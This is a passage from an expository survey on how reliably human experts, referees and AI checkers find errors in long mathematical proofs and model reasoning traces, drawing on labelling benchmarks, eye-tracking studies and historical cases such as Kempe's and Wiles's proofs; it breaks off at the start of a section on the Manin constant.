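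DeltaBench's labellers included 61 people with master's degrees and 13 with doctorates, in mathematics, computer science, physics, chemistry and biology. Three people labelled each trace, two reviewers checked their work, and another five people carried out spot checks. Some batches overlapped so that the researchers could measure how consistent the labels were and send back work that fell short. DeltaBench does not report the consistency rate, so readers cannot tell how often the experts agreed.

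The average cost was about $15 per item. If an item is a whole trace and the fee covered three labellers and two reviewers, each person would have received about $3. Reading an average trace once at ordinary speed takes about 14 minutes, so the pay would be about $13 an hour if they spent no time checking anything. The $15 may cover only part of the work, or some of the checks may have been quick.

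DeltaBench's labellers also started with more information than an ordinary reader. Automated checks had selected traces whose final answers were probably wrong, and the labellers judged the final answer before the sections. They usually had good reason to expect an error, so their main task was to locate it.

### Traces condensed before labelling

In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) judged raw traces too labour-intensive for experts to label in large numbers. They had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each trace as a linear solution of about seven steps, without the dead ends and repeated calculations. Experts then labelled more than 40,000 of these solutions, and about 2,200 of them became a test set.

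Wu and colleagues first tried the reasoning models' own summaries, but these left out crucial intermediate steps. They then had DeepSeek-V3 summarize the traces, telling it to write a solution with no logical gaps and to add nothing to the original. If the original has a gap, DeepSeek-V3 can't follow both instructions, and its summary might hide the error that the experts are supposed to find.

In a separate check, experts examined 50 solutions that the researchers' automated verifier had flagged. Two of the solutions were sound, but their summaries had introduced gaps. Those two summaries came from the original model rather than DeepSeek-V3, so the check doesn't show how often the condensed solutions in the test set had the same problem.

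Other projects dealt with length by leaving text out. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026), a study of reasoning about code, excluded traces of more than 3,000 thinking tokens to keep the labelling manageable. The remaining 104 traces still contained 3,943 segments, and the labellers only had to name each segment's role. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) cut traces to 4,096 characters before asking people whether the model had changed its approach. In *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026), people checked automatic labels on only two traces per language because even one took so long. None of these three tasks required finding errors, which would presumably have taken longer.

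### Agreement on the condensed solutions

Three experts with reference solutions judged each condensed solution independently. They looked for the first error but ignored flaws that two or three sentences could repair. Wu and colleagues accepted a solution as sound only if all three experts agreed, and as flawed if at least two placed the error within a two-step window. The table shows the agreement on flawed solutions in the test set.

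| Level of problem | Flawed solutions | All three experts agreed | Two of three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | 82 | 76.8% | 23.2% |
| High-school competition | 398 | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| Undergraduate | 600 | 100% | 0% |

The two-of-three rule is easy to satisfy by chance in a short solution. If three people each picked one of seven steps at random, at least two would pick the same step or neighbouring ones about 83% of the time. All three would pick from the same two neighbouring steps only about 13% of the time, so unanimous agreement is much better evidence that the experts found the same error.

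The perfect agreement on undergraduate problems is suspicious, because those problems should be harder to judge. That part of the test set has exactly 600 flawed and 600 sound solutions, and the researchers may have filled it by choosing only unanimous cases from a larger pool. At the other two levels, all three experts agreed on 403 of 480 flawed solutions, or 84%.

That 84% covers only the solutions that passed the rule. Wu and colleagues don't report how many failed, but if any did, the rate among all labelled solutions must have been lower. On the other hand, their verifier had given inconsistent verdicts on about 80% of the solutions they sent for labelling, so the experts probably saw harder cases than a random sample would contain.

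### Ninety minutes on a nine-step proof

Hard2Verify, a collection of olympiad proofs compiled by Pandit and colleagues, has the most complete record of working time. They employed 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Each of the 200 proofs went through one round of grading and then three of review.

On average, a proof took 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, and the longest took up to four hours. The 200 proofs contain 1,860 steps, so the first grading took roughly ten minutes per step. At these averages, grading and reviewing all the proofs would take 510 hours, which matches the reported total of more than 500, so the 63 minutes probably covers all three rounds of review combined.

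The annotators needed this much time even with the official solutions and access to the internet, Python, the algebra program Mathematica and language models. DeltaBench paid its labellers $15 per trace. They almost certainly worked much faster, since spending two and a half hours on each trace would have earned them about $6 an hour.

At ten minutes per step, the first grading of a 100-step trace would take about 17 hours. It could take much less, because steps in a raw trace are often simpler than steps in an olympiad proof. But a trace also contains abandoned approaches and corrections, which the annotators of these exam-style proofs seldom had to deal with.

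Some of the errors the experts caught would be easy to miss on a quick reading. In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality held for a single input and then treated it as true in general. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a problem into cases but left out a range of values. Recomputing each line would not have revealed either omission.

When a proof left out a case, the grading instructions required annotators to mark the proof's conclusion as the wrong step. Someone who pointed to the start of the case analysis would have found the same flaw but named a different step.

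Pandit and colleagues do not report how many labels the reviewers changed. That number would show how often one expert with ample time and good tools still got a step wrong.

### How often experts name the same step

Two projects from 2026 report how often experts agreed before anyone settled their disputes. In a pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave six annotators a training video and worked examples, then had them judge 18 model-written solutions to very hard physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They agreed on the exact step only 43% of the time, or 64% if answers one step apart counted as agreement.

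The 18 solutions answered only six questions, so these rates are rough. In the main study, Yeadon and colleagues compared physicists' labels with labels that two language models produced by debating each solution. The two sets agreed 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both marked a step, it was the same one 51% of the time, compared with about 15% by chance. The physicists labelled only 174 of the 237 solutions because of limited resources.

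*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agreement on much longer texts. Its 22 annotators, all master's or doctoral students in computer science, read logs of AI agents that had failed at tasks such as planning a trip or fixing software. These logs differ from reasoning traces because they record the agent's actions and tool results as well as its messages. They averaged 156 steps, and annotators had to find the earliest decisive error that remained uncorrected at the end.

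At step 73 of one log, the agent read a nightly lodging price as the total for two nights. It later corrected the food and activity budget but not the lodging price. A reader who noticed only the budget correction could easily have concluded that the plan was now right.

The researchers compared 310 pairs of independent labels. The two annotators named the same step in 40% of pairs, were within five steps of each other in 50%, and were more than 20 steps apart in 38%. On the physics solutions, many disagreements were about which of two neighbouring steps to blame, but on the agent logs, the annotators often picked entirely different parts of the text.

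This agreement rate also puts a limit on how often the average annotator could have been right. If an annotator names the correct step with probability *p*, two annotators working independently will both name it with probability *p*². They can also agree on a wrong step, so their total agreement is at least *p*². Agreement of 40.3% therefore means

*p* ≤ √0.403 ≈ 63%

Allowing for sampling error, this limit is between about 59% and 68%. If some logs were harder than others, the true average would be lower still. The annotators knew that every run had failed, and they had model-written summaries of the activity to help them navigate. This limit is the closest thing to a hit rate on long texts that any of these projects provides, although finding a decisive error in an agent log differs from finding the first error in a reasoning trace.

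### Disagreement about what to mark

Two experts can notice the same flaws and still choose different steps. In the physics pilot, the largest source of disagreement was how to treat exploratory reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues decided that a false statement counts as an error even in an approach the model later drops, but trying an unsuccessful approach doesn't.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) came from much of the same team as *OPV*, but it gave up labelling only the first error. The team found that model-written proofs often contain a minor slip before a more serious error, so a labeller who stops at the slip may miss the error that invalidates the proof. Their experts read each of 888 proofs to the end and separated fatal errors from recoverable ones. The resulting labels are more useful, but experts have to judge how serious each error is.

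Sometimes the text doesn't contain enough information to judge a step. For *ARBOR* (2026), a project on locating failures in long traces, four researchers judged individual steps that software had flagged, with the surrounding steps shown. Some of the flags concerned approaches the model had abandoned. In about one in eight of those cases, the researchers couldn't tell whether the abandoned approach would still have worked.

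### What disappears with the disputed items

Discarding disputed items makes sense when building a reliable test set, since some have no clear answer, but someone checking a real trace can't discard it just because it is hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues removed 60 of the 1,200 logs they reviewed because of unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or inadequate evidence. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), a collection of logic and science problems, three annotators read one another's reasons over two rounds, and the researchers discarded a solution if their verdicts still differed.

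A calculation shows how much this kind of selection can hide. Suppose three experts each look for the error in a flawed solution, and experts who miss it never choose the same wrong step. The researchers keep the solution if at least two experts agree. In the first case, every expert has a 94% chance of finding a given error. In the second, half the errors are obvious and every expert finds them, but each expert has only a 30% chance of finding each of the others.

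| | All errors equally hard | Half obvious, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance that an expert finds the error | 94% | 65% |
| Solutions discarded | 1% | 39% |
| Unanimous agreement among those kept | 84% | 84% |
| Experts' accuracy on those kept | 95% | 95% |

Both cases produce the 84% unanimous agreement found in the school and competition parts of the *OPV* test set. The experts also look equally accurate on the remaining solutions, although in the second case they miss more than a third of all errors. Readers can't tell from the published agreement which case applies unless they also know the discard rate. That rate can be large, since Zheng and colleagues discarded roughly 30%.

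If disputed items are kept, someone has to decide who was right. Yeadon and colleagues kept theirs, and the lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label. The lead author decided the labels of 42 of the 237 solutions this way, including 16 of the 24 that had a right answer but faulty reasoning. Reading the steps matters most for those 24 solutions, and two-thirds of their labels rest on one person's judgement.

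The labelling projects could produce a much better estimate from data they probably already have. They could compare each expert's first, independent label with the final one, keep the disputed items, and report the results by text length. DeltaBench, OPV and Hard2Verify have not published that comparison.

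## How mathematicians read proofs when they are observed

The labelling projects recorded what their experts decided but not how they read. Researchers in mathematics education have tracked mathematicians' eye movements, listened to them think aloud, and interviewed them about how they check papers for journals before publication. The most detailed experiment used proofs no longer than about nine lines. Studies of full research papers describe how people read, or say they read, but don't count the errors they miss.

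### Verdicts on six short proofs

*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) compared 12 research mathematicians with 18 first-year mathematics students at Loughborough University in England. Each person read six short proofs on a screen with no time limit and judged each one valid or invalid, while cameras built into the screen tracked their gaze. They spent about two minutes on each proof.

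Proofs 1 to 4 were student attempts to show that if *n*² is divisible by 3, then so is *n*. The experimenters presented Proofs 5 and 6 as submissions to a popular mathematics journal. Proofs 1, 4 and 6 contain clear mistakes. Proof 4 starts with *n* = 3*m*, which assumes the conclusion. Proof 6 includes the false claim that every number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3. The rest of Proof 6 follows correctly.

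| Proof | Clear mistake | Mathematicians who rejected it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 12 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| 2 | No | 5 of 12 | 7 of 18 |
| 3 | No | 7 of 12 | 14 of 18 |
| 4 | Yes | 12 of 12 | 7 of 18 |
| 5 | No | 6 of 12 | 7 of 18 |
| 6 | Yes | 12 of 12 | 10 of 18 |

The mathematicians rejected the clearly flawed proofs every time. The students rejected them 48% of the time and the other three proofs 52% of the time, so their verdicts were no help in identifying which proofs were flawed.

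The mathematicians' perfect score shows that experts can reliably detect a plain mistake in a few lines of elementary mathematics. But with only 12 readers, the true miss rate on any one proof could be as high as about 26%. The experiment also tested only whether readers noticed that a proof was wrong. Several mathematicians explained their objections aloud, but nobody had to name the faulty line.

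### Where the two groups looked

The students spent 55% of their reading time on formulae and the mathematicians 45%. Both groups looked at formulae for about six minutes in total, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which contain most of a proof's logic. The mathematicians also moved their gaze between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the students. Most of the extra moves were between neighbouring lines.

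Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for warrants, the often unstated reasons why one line follows from another. To test this, they counted how often readers of Proof 6 looked from a line to the one before it and back. Six of the transitions between lines needed a warrant and two did not. Mathematicians made an average of 14.9 more of these moves at the six transitions that needed a warrant than at the two that did not, while students made 5.0 more.

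The figures in this test appear to be totals, and six transitions offer three times as many chances to look back as two. A group that looked back more often everywhere would therefore also show a larger difference between the totals. The recordings show that mathematicians compared neighbouring lines more, but not that they did so specifically where a reason was missing. They also don't show that looking back made the mathematicians better at spotting mistakes, since the mathematicians also knew far more mathematics.

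### Whether mathematicians skim before they check

In a 2008 study, Keith Weber asked eight mathematicians how they checked proofs. Many said they first read quickly through a proof to see its structure and then went back for the details. The eye movements recorded at Loughborough did not fit this description. On average, the mathematicians there first looked at a proof's last line halfway through their reading time, and the students about two-thirds of the way through. One mathematician said afterwards that she normally scanned a proof before reading it line by line, but her recording did not show this.

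Weber and Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos reanalysed the recordings and argued that the mathematicians used a mixture of strategies that the averages didn't show. Taking each reading separately, they concluded that half of the mathematicians had read through Proof 5 within the first 30% of their time. Inglis and Alcock, in *Skimming* (2013), replied that this analysis counted a single early glance at the last line as a complete read-through. In one recording, the reader's gaze landed on the last line after 0.6% of the reading time and did not return there until 51%. A blink or head movement can produce a stray point like that. Skimming to the end requires an early look at the last line, but one such look doesn't show that the reader skimmed.

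Both sides accepted that the proofs might have been too short to need skimming. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, therefore tracked ten mathematicians reading research papers they had chosen themselves. The papers were 4 to 53 pages long, and the mathematicians read for 17 to 65 minutes. The researchers smoothed the tracking data to remove stray glances, then counted a reading as a skim if the reader reached the last third of the paper in the first third of the time. None of the ten readings met this test.

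In a survey of 118 US mathematicians, however, 92% had agreed that it was "not uncommon" for them to skim a proof in a respected journal before reading it line by line. Inglis and Alcock calculated that if 92% of readers skimmed, the chance of finding no skims in ten recordings would be about one in 100 billion. But this assumes that mathematicians who skim do so every time. If they skim only a quarter of the time, which could reasonably count as "not uncommon", the chance rises to about 7%.

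The two sides may also mean different things by skimming. Five of the ten readers looked briefly at the last third of their paper early on. Inglis and Alcock attribute this to checking the references, but a mathematician might call that skimming. They also suggest that mathematicians might call an entire hour spent on a paper a skim, if careful checking takes much longer.

Interviews can cover habits that develop over weeks of work, but only if people notice and remember them accurately. An eye tracker records where people look, but not why or whether they understand what they see. The recordings make it unlikely that mathematicians nearly always skim first, but they may sometimes do so. The ten mathematicians were reading to understand rather than to check, but this may not matter much, because *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension* (Panse, Alcock and Inglis, 2018) found negligible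 differences in eye movements between the two tasks. None of this work tested whether skimming first helps a reader find errors.

### Missed errors and different standards

The mathematicians split almost evenly on the three proofs without clear mistakes. Some may have missed a fault that others saw, or they may all have noticed the same gap but disagreed about whether it mattered. Proof 3, for example, goes directly from *n* × *n* = 3*x* to the conclusion that 3 divides *n*. The step is valid because 3 is prime, but the proof omits this reason. The verdict alone doesn't show whether a reader who accepted the step supplied the reason or didn't notice it was missing.

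Proof 5 finds the integral of 1/*x* by taking the formula for other powers of *x* and letting the exponent approach −1. One mathematician was willing to bet that it worked but objected that the author had not made clear which definitions of the logarithm and exponential the proof relied on. Another thought the proof was probably valid but worried about hidden assumptions. Both had noticed what was missing, so a reader who knowingly accepted the gap would be disagreeing with them about standards.

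In a larger study, *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one argument from undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians again disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. This suggests that the two fields have different standards, since there is no obvious reason why applied mathematicians would overlook more in elementary calculus. But those who rejected the argument were also more confident, perhaps because they had a specific objection that some of the others had not thought of. Missed problems may therefore explain part of the disagreement.

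Mathematicians agree much more about conventional proofs than about unconventional ones. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether five arguments counted as proofs. They strongly agreed that the proofs using standard methods were valid. They disagreed about one argument that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, and knew that colleagues might judge these two differently.

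Differences in readers' standards can distort scores for error finding. If Proof 2 were labelled "sound" in the reference, 42% of the mathematicians would be counted as raising a false alarm, even if they had all understood every line. One of them complained that the proof had most of the right ingredients but in the wrong order. Asking readers to name the faulty step and say what is wrong with it would distinguish complaints like this from reports of a mistaken calculation.

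### What referees say they check

Much of the evidence about refereeing comes from mathematicians' own accounts, and the skimming dispute is a reason to treat these with some caution. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 95 people, 87 of them journal editors, and collected 100 technical reports by referees. Journals usually ask only one referee to check a paper's proofs. The interviewees said this took them eight to ten hours on average, though some had spent 50 hours or more on a paper.

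Most referees look for a paper's overall structure and then concentrate on the places where they expect difficulty, rather than reading every line with equal care. One said he might open a 70-page paper on a familiar problem at page 37 because he already knew where the hard part had to be. Another read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and believed the rest because it seemed plausible. Some referees also admit in their written reports that they did not check everything in detail.

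Editors disagree about how much checking to expect. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, surveyed 13 editors. Of the 11 who answered a question about checking proofs, six wanted referees to check all the proofs in detail and five wanted them to check some. On average, the editors estimated that 52.3% of referees did a good job of checking correctness. That figure is an opinion from a very small sample, and it doesn't measure the share of errors that referees catch.

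Referees read more closely when something seems out of place, such as a result stronger than the methods should allow or a sudden drop in detail. They also consider the author's record, and trust established authors more in the areas those authors know best. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* (Davies, Miller and Infante, 2021), nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on whether a colleague or an undergraduate had supposedly written them.

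Many mathematicians also test a doubtful claim on examples. All nine mathematicians interviewed for *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (Weber and Mejia-Ramos, 2011) said examples made them more confident that a proof was correct. In Weber's 2008 study, one person accepted a proof after checking an uncertain step on a single example. This check can easily miss an error. The false claim in Proof 6 holds for eight of the twelve numbers 5, 9, 13, ..., 49, so one picked at random would support the claim two times in three.

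These shortcuts are understandable, because checking every inference in a long proof can still leave considerable doubt. Weber and Mejia-Ramos describe a reader's confidence in a whole proof as the product of the reader's confidence in each inference. If the doubts are independent, a reader who is 99% sure of each of 100 inferences should be only 37% sure that all of them are right. A reader can gain more confidence in the theorem by looking at the main idea, but that doesn't show that every step is valid. One of the nine interviewees said that even as a referee he did not always check each step, because if the main idea worked, the details probably would too.

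Greiffenhagen's interviewees said they rarely found a mistake that invalidated a result. More often, they reached a step they could not follow and asked the author to explain it. Occasionally, a referee remained unconvinced but could not point to an error. Rowland (2024), who has refereed more than 90 papers, writes in *How to referee a math paper* that he usually can't certify a paper as correct or find an error in the hours he has.

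### What carries over to reasoning traces

Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade proofs written by AI systems, and that seven of ten problems received a passing grade across four systems. The grades don't show how many errors the graders missed.

Comparing neighbouring lines should help with traces too, particularly when a calculation changes a value without explanation. But readers of Proof 6 never had to connect lines more than a few apart, and in a raw trace the gap may be hundreds of lines. Testing claims on examples transfers better to traces, because a counterexample refutes a claim regardless of who wrote it or how long the text is.

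Knowing where the difficulty should be is less useful for checking a model's work. The wrong ratio in the theatre problem was in the first step, which a referee might have skipped as routine. A drop in detail is also a weaker warning sign in scratch work than in a finished paper.

An author's reputation is even harder to replace. Referees rely on an author's years of published work in a particular area, and the author can lose that reputation if errors come to light. A model's benchmark scores are a poor substitute because they mostly measure how often its answers are right. Readers can ask a model to explain a step they can't follow, much as a referee asks an author. The explanation may help them judge whether the step is valid, even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model produced the step.

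## Errors that referees missed in long mathematical proofs

Referees who check the hard parts of a paper closely and skim the rest will sometimes miss a mistake. Mathematicians know of many such mistakes, but only because something later exposed them, such as a counterexample, a more patient reader or a computer check. Nobody knows how many errors referees caught before publication or how many are still hidden, so we can't use the known cases to estimate how often referees miss errors. The known cases do show which kinds of mistake get past experts and how long they can last. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (Brent, 2021) describes several by highly regarded mathematicians that went unnoticed for many years, along with some of Brent's own.

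### Kempe's map colouring

In 1879, the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. The proof was only eight pages long, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years.

Every map has a country with five or fewer neighbours. Kempe left that country blank, assumed that the rest of the map had a valid colouring, and tried to free a colour for the blank country. For example, he started from a red neighbour and found every country he could reach from it by passing only through red and yellow countries. Swapping red and yellow throughout this chain keeps the colouring valid and turns the red neighbour yellow.

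In the hardest case, the blank country's five neighbours are coloured, in order, red, blue, red, green and yellow. To free red for the blank country, Kempe had to recolour both red neighbours. When no simpler swap worked, he could swap red and yellow in a chain containing the red neighbour between blue and green, which turned that neighbour yellow. He could then swap red and green in a chain containing the other red neighbour, which turned it green. Either swap alone is valid, but if a yellow country in the first chain borders a green country in the second, making both swaps turns both countries red, which spoils the colouring.

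In 1890, Percy Heawood published a map of 25 countries on which Kempe's method for proving the four colour theorem fails. Kempe admitted the mistake but could not repair it. The theorem is true, but Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken needed a computer to prove it in 1976. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, recalls the long debate that followed about whether an argument that no human can survey counts as a proof.

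Each of Kempe's two swaps is valid on its own, so a reader who checked them separately would find no error. Kempe wrongly assumed that the swaps would also be valid when made together. Experts missed this mistake in an eight-page paper, and in a long reasoning trace the two steps could be hundreds of lines apart.

### A gap that a referee found

Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, which says that *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. The manuscript was about 200 pages, probably several times the length of a 27,000-token trace, and the journal divided it among six referees. One of them, Nicholas Katz, spent the summer on his part and emailed Wiles whenever he could not follow a step. Wiles answered quickly until late August, when Katz asked a question that Wiles could not resolve.

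Wiles needed an upper limit on the size of a certain algebraic object. His method required an Euler system, a large family of elements that fit together in a precise way. His construction of that family was incomplete, so he had not proved the limit. In September 1994, Wiles and his former student Richard Taylor found a way around the gap, and the completed proof appeared in 1995.

Katz had heard Wiles lecture on the same method that spring without noticing the problem. He found it only when he questioned the written argument line by line, with Wiles available to answer. Referees rarely check papers this way, because they usually spend hours on the proofs rather than a whole summer.

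### Voevodsky's undetected errors

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, described two of his own errors in a 2014 essay, *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*. One was in a paper that several groups had studied in seminars and used in their own work since 1993. In 1999 and 2000 he lectured on the material while another mathematician, Pierre Deligne, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. He proved a weaker lemma that was enough for all the applications and published a corrected argument in 2006.

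Voevodsky's second error was in a paper he published with Mikhail Kapranov around 1990. They claimed that a kind of algebraic structure, in which the rules for combining paths hold exactly, could describe every shape up to continuous deformation. In 1998, Carlos Simpson argued that no such structure correctly describes the surface of an ordinary ball, but he could not say which step of the original proof was wrong. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky remained sure of the result until 2013.

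Voevodsky's explanation was that people rarely check a technical argument in detail if they trust the author and the argument resembles others they know to be correct. Referees describe taking the same shortcuts. The mathematicians Greiffenhagen interviewed said that peer review adds only "a bit of certainty" and that results gain acceptance as other people use them. But years of use did not expose the faulty lemma, because people can use a lemma without checking the steps of its proof, and everything they had built on this one was still true.

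### The Kepler proof that referees could not certify

In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space. The proof had roughly 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The text reduced the problem to several thousand possible arrangements, and the programs ruled them out by solving about 100,000 optimization problems.

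The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. After four years they said they were 99% certain that the proof was correct, but they could not certify all the computer calculations and had no energy left to continue. The journal published the theoretical part in 2005.

Hales then organized a project to write the whole proof in a language that a computer could check. In 2010, he and five colleagues published a revision that listed errors in the original text, none of which overturned the theorem. The team finished the formal proof in 2014. Because the formal proof followed a reorganized version of the argument, it established the theorem but did not verify every line that the referees had read.

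Errors in computer-assisted proofs can also survive publication. *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit* (2026) examined a proof in *Communications in Mathematical Physics* and found that the 2025 journal version still contained all the mathematical errors identified in the preprint. Some were misprints that the surrounding argument or the code did not repeat. Others were "certificate errors", where the published proof or code fails to establish something the argument needs. Fixing these errors requires a new argument or calculation, but they do not imply that the theorem is false.

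### Fatal and repairable errors

An error is fatal if nobody can repair the argument well enough to prove the main result. Kempe's error was fatal to his proof, although the theorem was true. Kapranov and Voevodsky's result was false, so no repair could prove it. The faulty lemma in Voevodsky's other paper could be repaired. A reader who finds a wrong step often can't tell at first whether it is fatal. Wiles, for example, spent a year on the gap in his proof.

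One of the few counts of errors found by a human reader comes from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, quoted in the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein's list of flawed proofs. The mathematician George Bergman had reviewed published papers for *Mathematical Reviews*, and Lamport went through 51 of those reviews. He counted 17 papers, exactly a third, in which Bergman had found an error. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 47%, and the papers assigned to Bergman are not a random sample of mathematics. They had normally been refereed before he saw them.

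Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) examined theorem statements rather than proofs in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. They rewrote the main results of 50 of the 207 papers that the journal published between 2020 and mid-2026 in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematics. They reviewed the Lean versions themselves, then had AI models compare them with the papers. In seven papers, the models found a missing assumption that made the printed theorem false. Human reviewers had already found slips in two other papers. One had a definition with "least" where the author meant "greatest", and the other left out a condition on two sets.

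The researchers describe essentially all of these slips as trivial. The table gives four examples.

| Subject of the theorem | Missing assumption | Problem without it |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds in random structures | A size ℓ is at least 2 | If ℓ = 1, its logarithm is 0, and the theorem puts a positive probability at or below zero |
| Random polynomials | The degree is at least 3 | The theorem is false for degree 2 |
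| Marton's conjecture on sets | The set is not empty | The theorem does not hold for the empty set |
| Dirichlet polynomials | A parameter *T* is greater than 1 | The inequality can fail at *T* = 1 |

Seven in 50 is 14%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 26%. The researchers mostly chose theorems that were easy to state in Lean, so this is not an estimate for the whole journal. It also isn't the share of papers whose referees made a serious mistake, because an expert reading about a set of numbers will usually assume that the set isn't empty and may see no need to say so.

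By 2 October 2026, other groups had submitted accepted formal proofs of 40 of the 50 statements, so those 40 theorems are true in their corrected form. The groups did not have to follow the printed proofs, which could therefore still contain mistakes.

Formalizing a proof, and not just its statement, can expose errors in the argument. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes this for part of a major result in quantum computing theory. The project produced 25 notes about 20 suspected discrepancies. Two notes led to changes in the conditions of the main theorem, and five corrected the size of error bounds. Another three concerned mismatches that the team fixed in the formalization without changing the paper's statements, so a suspected gap can come from the translation into formal language.

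Machine-learning researchers have found many smaller mistakes in published work. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) reviewed 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263. They judged 86 of those substantive, meaning that the mistake could change a result, alter its interpretation or seriously confuse a reader. They chose papers in which the checker had flagged at least one substantive mistake, so these proportions are probably higher than usual. Most machine-learning papers also rely less on proof than papers in pure mathematics do.

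Authors' own corrections and withdrawals are another source of evidence, especially on arXiv, where mathematicians post papers before publication. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) collects papers whose authors fixed a flawed lemma or theorem, so these errors were repairable. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) uses withdrawn papers, where the errors are more likely to be fatal. Neither collection gives an error rate, because authors correct only the mistakes they know about and many of the papers had not yet been refereed. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) found about 2,600 withdrawn mathematics articles, but this count doesn't give an error rate either, because authors withdrew some of them for administrative reasons or because the result was already known.

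### Eleven OpenAI preprints and ten earlier results

Two reviews of mathematics produced by OpenAI's models seem to conflict. One found a mistake in every paper it covered, and the other found no surviving substantive error in any main result.

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) carried out the first review with OSVerify, a tool they had built. One part of the tool looks for possible errors in the whole proof, then in smaller and smaller pieces of it. The other part decides whether each suspected error is real and, if so, whether it invalidates the proof. The researchers reasoned that judging a specific objection is easier than finding one.

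OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that claimed to solve central problems in their areas. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived revision. OpenAI's internal models had missed the mistakes, so this is not evidence about human referees. Since every preprint was flawed, the review also can't show how often OSVerify would raise a false alarm on a sound paper.

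In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 reports on ten results that OpenAI had released on 1 August. They did not rework the proofs. Some reports recalculated constants or checked individual lemmas, while others focused on the structure of a proof or its relation to earlier work. Three of the ten results had only one report each.

The two sets do not overlap. Liu traces the eleven preprints to a release of 722 manuscripts on 6 October, almost four weeks after the date on Sienicki and Sienicki's audit. The two reviews also used different standards.

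| | OSVerify review | Human audit |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Eleven preprints from the October release | Ten results from the August release |
| Examples | Kakeya sets in four dimensions, distances in the plane | Sphere packing, quantum games |
| Formal proofs at release | About half of the 722 manuscripts were unverified | Lean proofs of all ten results |
| Error counted | Any nontrivial mistake in the paper | A substantive error in a main result |
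| Finding | At least one in every paper | None that survived review |

The findings are therefore compatible, because a paper can contain a false lemma or a faulty calculation and still prove its main theorem once its errors are corrected. The eleven preprints might also have passed by the audit's standard. Running OSVerify on the ten August manuscripts would show how much of the difference comes from the standard rather than the papers.

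The eleven preprints dealt with unusually prominent problems, so they are also a poor guide to the other 711 manuscripts, some of which had more serious errors. According to Liu, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within days over a sign error and revised fourteen.

The audit shows that reviewers can make mistakes too. In an early report on the quantum result, a reviewer objected to a formula in which an event and its opposite seemed to have been swapped. The published formula had a bar over one symbol, meaning that the event did not happen, but software had dropped the bar when extracting the text from the PDF. The objection was correct only for the extracted formula, and the audit records its withdrawal.

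Two reviewers found no error in another of the ten results, a volume bound known as Ehrhart's conjecture, but they disagreed about how much they had been able to verify. One recommended minor revision, while the other wanted major revision because several analytic steps were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the result as "verification incomplete", which is more informative than recording that neither reviewer found an error.

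Later research supports some of the conclusions without checking the original proofs. For example, another mathematician proved a stronger version of OpenAI's result about the difficulty of finding the nearest point in a lattice. The stronger theorem implies OpenAI's result if the two papers use the same definitions. Like the continued use of Voevodsky's lemma, it is evidence about the conclusion but not about each step of the original proof.

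### Twelve clean checks of a flawed draft

In *On The Manin Constant* (October 2026), Chi, Liu and Nie proved Yuri Manin's 1971 conjecture that a scaling factor attached to certain elliptic curves, which are curves given by cubic equations, is always 1 or −1. AI models produced the proof after a series of prompts from the mathematicians.

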